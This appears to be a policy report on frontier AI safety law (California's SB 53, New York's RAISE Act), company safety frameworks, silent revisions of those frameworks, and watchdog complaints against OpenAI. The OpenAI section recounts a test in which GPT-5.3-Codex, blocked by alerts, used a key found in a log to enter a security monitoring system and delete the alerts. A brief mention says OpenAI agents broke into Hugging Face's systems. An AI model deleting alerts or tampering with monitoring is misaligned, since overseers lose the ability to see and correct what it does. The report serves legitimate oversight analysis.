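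The law defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than the name suggests. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. The only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage is one in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report annually on incidents to the governor and legislature, without naming companies.

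Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

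Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest of these companies.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

The most unusual feature of SB 53 is that a company writes its own rules and the state then holds it to them. Suppose one developer promises in its safety framework to have an outside laboratory test every frontier model before release, while a rival promises outside tests "where appropriate". If both release a model without an outside test, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not.

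Tarn's lawyers would presumably advise it to copy its rival's wording, and the act allows this. Tarn could drop the promise as long as it published the new version and its reason within 30 days. No official would have to approve the change or the reason. Tarn would remain liable for any breach of the old promise committed while that promise was in force.

A binding commitment is still more useful than a voluntary one, such as the testing schedule that Anthropic missed in 2024. A large developer that breaks its framework now risks a lawsuit. Outsiders who compare its documents can report what they find to the attorney general, as watchdogs did when they complained about OpenAI in 2026. The 30-day rule also gives them a dated explanation to examine whenever a company weakens a commitment.

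### Reasons on the record, and reasons scholars have added

Lawmakers never voted directly on whether to choose disclosure or continuous monitoring, because neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have placed state inspectors inside a company. The record contains their reasons for relying on disclosure, and some of those reasons also count against continuous monitoring.

The act's findings describe transparency as a way to "leverage industry expertise", and the committee's staff quoted the working group's view that developers have the fullest information about their models. A state inspector would have to learn much of that information from the developer's staff.

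Newsom's veto message also said he wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology, because detailed rules may soon be out of date, and that he wanted evidence before the state chose stricter ones. The committee's analysis describes this need for evidence as an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Lawmakers who act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. Compulsory disclosure gathers evidence in the meantime with little extra work, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use. The legislators also included a finding that they might later need further laws for smaller developers.

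Security concerns also appear in the record, but only as an objection to sharing documents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the regular summaries of internal risk. The legislature kept the summaries and made them confidential. The same concern applies more strongly to continuous monitoring, because a spy could bribe or hack an official with standing access to an unreleased model. The business groups did not extend their argument to monitoring.

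The argument that the state has too few staff comes mostly from scholars. Bommasani and colleagues cite "limited governmental resources" as a reason to publish information widely, so that journalists, academics and other citizens can look for problems. The act's findings endorse the group's principles in general but do not mention a lack of staff. A June paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further than Newsom on why rules become outdated quickly. It argues that any rule tied to a model's features, such as the computing power used to train it, may soon miss its target, and that governments should regulate the large companies themselves. SB 53 combines the two approaches, with a computing threshold for models and a revenue test for companies.

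Another paper, published a month later by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), argues that state bills shifted away from liability and towards transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts more weight on the hope that disclosure will supply the information future policy needs.

The political explanation best accounts for what the law leaves out. Expertise, speed and the need for evidence are good reasons to make companies publish, but not to drop independent audits. The working group wanted independent checks because they would provide better evidence, and the bill included them until shortly before the final vote. The committee's staff recorded that the bill's backers cut them "to address opposition concerns". Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. SB 53 does the same, and now covers mainly the largest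 companies, but he signed it, which suggests that he cared more about the weight of the obligations than their scope.

Some of the industry has since come to support continuous monitoring. OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in 2026, has asked for monitoring to be mandatory.

### Making firms plan

Legal scholars called this kind of law management-based regulation long before frontier AI. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished three points at which a government can intervene in a firm's work. It can prescribe a technique, such as a particular filter for a factory chimney. It can set a result, such as a maximum amount of smoke, and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Or it can intervene earlier, at the planning stage, and require the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures to control them, and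 record whether staff follow the procedures.

Coglianese and Lazer argued that mandatory planning makes most sense when a regulator can neither prescribe a technique nor set a required result effectively. Prescribing a technique works when firms are similar and everyone knows which technique is best, while setting a result works when the regulator can measure it at a reasonable cost.

Food safety is one of their examples. Processing plants differ too much for one set of procedures to suit them all, and nobody can test every portion of fish for bacteria. In the 1990s, American regulators therefore began to require seafood and meat processors to find the points in their production where contamination could occur. The plant sets a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, checks whether each batch meets it, and records what staff did when one did not.

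Frontier AI meets the condition that results are hard to measure. A regulator can't judge a developer by counting catastrophes, because they are rare and even one would be too many. Pre-release tests are a poor substitute so far, and Bommasani and colleagues call current methods "nascent and ad hoc". Prescribing a technique is also hard, though for a different reason than in food regulation. Only a few companies build frontier models and their methods are fairly similar, but those methods change so quickly that a detailed rule could be obsolete within a year or two.

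An AI developer's safety plan is harder to check than a food company's. A food inspector knows what temperature kills salmonella and can recognise a bad plan from the plant's own log. Nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for how much help a model may give a would-be bomb-maker, or for how strong its safeguards must be. AI developers also have a weaker commercial incentive to prevent harm, because most victims of a catastrophe would not be their customers, whereas a food company loses customers if its food makes them ill. A developer may well write a plan and not follow it unless somebody checks.

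Government inspectors must be present during slaughter in American slaughterhouses, and the planning rules of the 1990s added to their work without replacing them. Planning rules can therefore exist alongside continuous monitoring. The theory behind such rules gives California a good reason to let developers write their own plans, but no reason to leave those plans unchecked.

### The case for the law and the case against it

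Supporters mostly defend SB 53 as a first step. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for Carnegie, Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others argue that the law eases the evidence dilemma by making companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices. New York and Illinois have already copied parts of the law. *Trust but Verify* also says California still needs a stronger system of outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and an answer to AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors have a stake in the subject. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report that proposed the approach, and Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group and contributed to both reports, now works at Anthropic.

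John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). His support makes it harder to dismiss the law as the project of people who want to slow AI down.

In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic also warned that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, since it already published most of what SB 53 requires and its rivals would now have to catch up. But the warning is consistent with what happened in 2025, when several companies voluntarily disclosed less than they had the year before.

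Critics reply that describing safety work is a poor substitute for safety. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the law against ten principles on a four-level scale, and the law doesn't reach the top level on any of them.

| Rating | Principles |
|---|---|
| Partial | Security, transparency, cooperation |
| Vague | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centred design, reliability |
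| Absent | Data stewardship, explainability |

The law lacks independent audits, real-time monitoring, a dedicated regulator and any power to stop a dangerous release. The analysis notes that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles but that its stronger provisions were "politically rejected". The ratings depend on the choice of principles, and some cover matters outside the law's purpose. The law scores zero on data stewardship, for example, although another California law, AB 2013, already requires developers to publish information about their training data. The lack of independent audits is a more serious fault, because the working group itself considered outside checks essential.

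Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and verification, and concludes that disclosure is not enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom has said that the law "does a little, not enough", although he called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

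SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which matters if enforcement depends on whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" overstates the problem, because other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, which now includes a large developer breaking its own framework. SB 53 still leaves a gap in protection for contractors and for employees outside the safety team who see a danger that breaks no law.

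California may yet move closer to monitoring. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on compulsory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, and emergency shutdown (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state has also passed laws setting up a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and a register of everyone who audits AI, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

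### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version was tougher than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, protected contractors who reported problems, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

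Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and the attorney general can sue them.

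New York's amended act still allows closer scrutiny than California's law in two ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates a specialised oversight office, which California lacks. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that the state could pass confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no record to judge yet. In 2026, Illinois went further than either state by making outside audits compulsory.

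### Whether federal law will override the states

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides these acts. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Department of Justice has since set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it cannot repeal them.

The main proposal now is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who have not formally introduced it. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would override, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the draft would require assessment by an independent third party, so it would not simply replace California's rule with a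 weaker one. OpenAI published a rival plan in June 2026. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that plan would write the main requirements of the three states' laws into federal law and then override the states.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Until Congress acts, the states may set the national standard in practice, because companies are likely to follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

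In August 2026, leading developers agreed at the White House to a voluntary federal framework that lets officials review frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the public would not, for now, see the framework. Federal officials may learn things about a model that no California transparency report contains, but without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check whether the companies or the government are following it.

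## Twelve safety frameworks: what they commit to and how the commitments change

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so what the frameworks promise matters much more than before. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. They assessed only what each framework commits its company to do, leaving out system cards, research papers and private practice.

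### How the frameworks scored

The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies in these industries look for hazards, decide how much risk they will accept, bring the risk below that level, and assign someone to check. These four tasks carry equal weight in the final score. A framework can earn between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a commitment worded "we will" earns more than one worded "we may consider".

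One criterion asks whether the company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. For example, it might name a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. Meta scored 75% because it listed the outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% because it named a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but none for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term.

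A stricter criterion also requires a probability, for example a less than 1% chance per year of damage above $500 million. No company scored more than 10% on this criterion. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a reader cannot tell whether it would accept a one-in-ten chance of such harm or only a one-in-a-million chance.

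Overall, Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

Some gaps appear in nearly every framework. Eight companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not already on their lists, and the other four scored 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside testers report their findings without interference, which is probably the most important gap for outside scrutiny.

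### Whether the comparison with older industries is fair

Airlines and nuclear operators learned to manage risk over decades, often from accidents. There is not yet an agreed way to calculate the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, so marking a company down for not stating that chance may seem unfair. Stelling and colleagues partly accept this objection, calling their criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and saying that low scores may be natural in so young a field.

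They also calculated what they call the peer ceiling by combining the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind those scores would score 51%, nearly three times the median, and at least one AI company has already promised each of these practices.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
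| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The objection is strong for risk analysis, where even the best answers combined reach only 28%, but weak for governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer, set up a board committee or hire an auditor without new science. Each of these measures already appears in at least one framework.

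Still, the overall ceiling may be somewhat too high for the leading developers. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as frontier developers. Companies with less capable models give up little by promising to be careful with dangerous ones. G42, for example, scored 90% for promising yearly external audits.

The scores are also weak evidence of how companies behave. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company may do more than it promises, or it may do less. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report it had committed to.

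Finally, the scores go out of date. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists later versions of six of the twelve frameworks, including Anthropic's. Two companies changed theirs while Stelling and colleagues were still working. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". xAI replaced a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards with a statement that it only "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether changes like these reflect experience or a retreat from earlier commitments unless companies list the changes and their reasons.

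### How to measure a silent revision

Louis Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how much readers can learn about a revision from the company's own account of it. He collected every public version he could find of the twelve companies' frameworks, and the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven companies had published more than one version, and he compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions sentence by sentence.

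The unit is a commitment, meaning a statement that the company will do something, however weakly it puts it ("must", "aim to", "may"). For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the later one. He recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document, and he then looked for commitments that were new. A change counts as material if it alters any of six things:

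- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who must act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose, and to whom
- what follows from a given result.

Rewording a sentence at the same strength does not count, and neither does moving it to another page.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta states in its changelog that the rule for models in the "high" risk class went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu coded this weakening as announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve months. The company mentions "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog but not that the discussions could become less frequent, so the change is only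 partly announced.

According to Zhu, Anthropic's changelog does not mention a change to its safety policy. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The second version, of October 2024, let it use interim measures instead, if they gave the same level of assurance. In the changelog, which is still printed at the back of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

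From these codes Zhu calculates two rates:

- strict silent revision rate = (partly announced + silent changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient silent revision rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

The strict rate treats a vague hint as no announcement, and the lenient rate gives the company credit for it.

### Anthropic's largest revision, counted

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the old version and found that only nine survived without material change. Of the other 60, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 and strengthened four. It also added 26 commitments, making 86 material changes in all.

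Of these, Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and left 27 unmentioned. The strict rate, which counts both the partly announced and the unmentioned, is (31 + 27) ÷ 86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only the unmentioned, is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

One partly announced change affects when Anthropic must reassess its models. Under version 2.2, a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure of the resources behind a model) was one of the triggers for a full assessment. Version 3.0 instead schedules reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the schedule but not the removal of the trigger. The unannounced changes include dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its plans for security audits into a separate compliance document and made them less specific, without saying in the announcement where to find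 them.

Even the strict rate is fairly generous to the company. Version 3.0 dropped version 2.2's promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances, and the announcement never mentions deletion. Zhu still counted the change as announced, because Anthropic had said in general terms that it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments".

Zhu counted more than 14,000 words in Anthropic's account of the revision but only three separate items. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to record the differences from the previous version in its changelog, but the entry for that version describes it as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Anthropic has since improved on this by publishing a redline, which marks every insertion and deletion, with each of the four later revisions.

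### The pattern across companies

Eight of Zhu's twelve pairs came with some account of the changes. The other four, all revisions by xAI, have no rate because xAI published no account of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
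| OpenAI, first to second framework | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to second framework | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, first to second framework | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

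Longer accounts were not much more informative. The strict rate tended to be lower when the company listed more items, though eight revisions are too few to measure this relationship well.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the weakening changes would make up slightly less than half of the total. Not every addition is a strengthening, since a new commitment can be limited to what a developer "may" do, but the frameworks have added commitments in some areas while loosening them in others.

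Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the difference nearly disappears (33% against 30%). Companies therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often, but were less likely to make clear that it had become weaker. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds. One of them had referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers to acceleration from "historical rates" and gives no number. Zhu does not infer that companies hide such changes on purpose, since the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

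Some changes come without a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the text of version 1.1 of its framework but kept the version number. The new text no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu designed the measure, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents. Claude, a language model, did the first round of coding under his rules. To test the results, Zhu had Claude repeat the work three times, re-examined every row on which a run disagreed with him, and gave a sample of fifty to two other Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also made two of the eight revisions in the table.

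The two other models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Their agreement on the second question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is especially sensitive to this judgement. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

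The rates also depend on the unit of counting, because splitting one commitment into three turns a single omission into three. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. It is safe to say that these companies left a large part of their changes unexplained, but the exact percentages, and especially the ranking of companies, are less certain.

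Both rates also weight every change equally. Anthropic announced the most important change in any of these documents and defended it at length.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set out "AI Safety Levels", groups of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. If a model needed the third level of security and Anthropic did not have it ready, the company would pause the training of any other model that proved equally capable. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

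Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits, among other things, to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger security, good enough to stop most state hackers, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but its own safeguards do not yet match theirs.

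Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

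In its announcement, Anthropic added that the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models arrive before such trials finish. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

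Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have to stop work, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed the threshold. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls, but he did not want its risk assessments to depend on people resisting it.

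In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, set out the case against the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer breaks a famous promise. They add that a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments and rivals to act together. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return. Finally, they argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

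Karnofsky thinks a pause would have failed as a warning because the evidence of danger was so unclear. He expects that most people would have seen it as a false alarm and some competitors as an opportunity. No leading developer has paused for long enough to test this. His argument would be much weaker if a model's danger became obvious.

The old promise was also weaker than many readers believed. From the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Partly for this reason, Williams and Freund came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it will not keep.

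The revision makes Anthropic's commitment to pause harder for outsiders to check, but it adds regular public reports. Outsiders could have seen, at least roughly, whether Anthropic paused, but they can hardly check the new conditions, which depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to say whether the conditions apply. The company now publishes a "Risk Report" every three to six months, which must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks and must cover internal models that pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of non-binding goals. But Anthropic writes the reports and judges its own progress towards the goals. It must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a model of the highest capability and omits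 information that a safety researcher would consider important.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. California's law requires a published justification, and the European Union's code of practice requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company could meet either requirement with a general statement like Microsoft's. Zhu's figures show no improvement since California's law took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five since, but there are too few cases to judge the law's effect.

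A redline would meet Zhu's proposed duty almost automatically, and Anthropic's practice shows that it is feasible. Anthropic's redline of the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the written summaries did not make two of them clear. But the redline did not show the direction of those two changes. For a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, a redline would probably mark nearly all the text as deleted or inserted, and a list of material changes would help much more. Because the coders in Zhu's study largely agreed on which changes were material, a regulator could plausibly check whether such a list was complete.

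The drawback is that a company may respond by promising less in the first place. A list of weakened commitments is easy for the press to report, and a company with vague commitments has fewer to weaken. Karnofsky says he would have argued for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known that people would treat later loosening as dishonourable. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments can also expose a company to legal liability. Meta's revision of April 2026 is some evidence to the contrary, since it added 57 commitments when California's law was already in force. The overall effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the promises that companies considered and left out.

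A company can also keep its ambitious promises separate from its legal ones. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses California's requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. That document has the kind of itemised changelog Zhu wants, but when he collected his sources, the three earlier versions were no longer on the site that hosts it. Readers could see what Anthropic said it had changed but could not compare the texts. A rule requiring companies to list changes would therefore also need to require them to keep old versions public. Even then, a company could make only modest promises in the document that the state enforces, because California prescribes the subjects a framework must cover but not how demanding its commitments must be.

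## OpenAI's system cards compared with its own safety frameworks: the 2026 watchdog complaints

The Midas Project, a small nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, tracks how AI companies change and break their own safety policies. It publishes its findings on a dashboard called Watchtower. In 2026 it twice accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. Both times it used only public documents, comparing one of OpenAI's safety frameworks with the company's system cards.

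### The "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex writes software and can carry out long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, it was the first model that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Staff had no definitive evidence that the model could automate serious attacks. But it had passed the thresholds on all three sets of hacking tests, so they could not rule this out and applied the rating as a precaution. In the most realistic set, where a model attacks an imitation network, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor.

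In one scenario, the model set off so many alerts that the test blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used the key to enter the network's security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. The model was following instructions from OpenAI's staff to attack the network, but a model that can delete alerts in a test might also be able to delete them from the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it.

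OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses that danger in a table that, for each threshold, describes the risk in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. The first complaint depends on how those two columns relate.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards column | Before using such a model on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must have safeguards "against misalignment" that meet its High standard, which an appendix describes |
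| Framework, risk column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's safeguards could compromise its ability to track all other risks |
| System card | The safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Misalignment here means a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without a person directing them.

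The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally. On that reading, GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating meant that OpenAI needed the safeguards, which it did not appear to have. OpenAI reads the condition in the risk column as also applying to the safeguards column. In a system card note, its staff wrote that they had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that they would clarify it in future versions.

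### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework generally matches safeguards to risks, and the only risk in that row that involves a model escaping OpenAI's controls depends on autonomy. The safeguards column is also headed "guidelines". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but qualifies this with "probably", so at least one careful outside reader had found the wording uncertain.

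The appendix cited in the safeguards column counts against OpenAI's reading. It gives five kinds of argument that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough to meet the requirement. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, with autonomy tests as the evidence. This argument would have little use on OpenAI's reading, because a model without long-range autonomy would never face the requirement.

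The difference determines who has the burden of proof. If a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, OpenAI must show that the model lacks autonomy before using it widely inside the company, but if autonomy triggers the requirement, OpenAI need not add these safeguards until somebody finds that the model is autonomous.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was calling them ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's essay setting out the Midas Project's evidence, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler also concluded that the wording was clear.

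SB 53 would have allowed the update to the plan that Calvin mentioned. OpenAI could have added the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to its framework before the release and published its reason within 30 days. The Midas Project would then have had no broken promise to report, even though OpenAI's conduct would have been the same.

### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI also defended itself on the facts. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations". The spokesperson added that the company's own experts had confirmed this, including its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the framework.

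In the system card, OpenAI admits that it has no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy evaluations, which measure related abilities. One of these was TerminalBench, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, but the card has no TerminalBench results. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

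The card's other findings are mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model early, saw it produce new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. OpenAI's own staff wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. A reader cannot tell from these findings whether the model could have carried out a long attack alone, and OpenAI's staff may not have known either.

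OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High for cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It also could not rule out long-range autonomy with robust tests, but in that case it treated the absence of evidence as sufficient to assume the model lacked it. A company may have good reasons for being more cautious about one risk than another, but the system card does not explain this choice.

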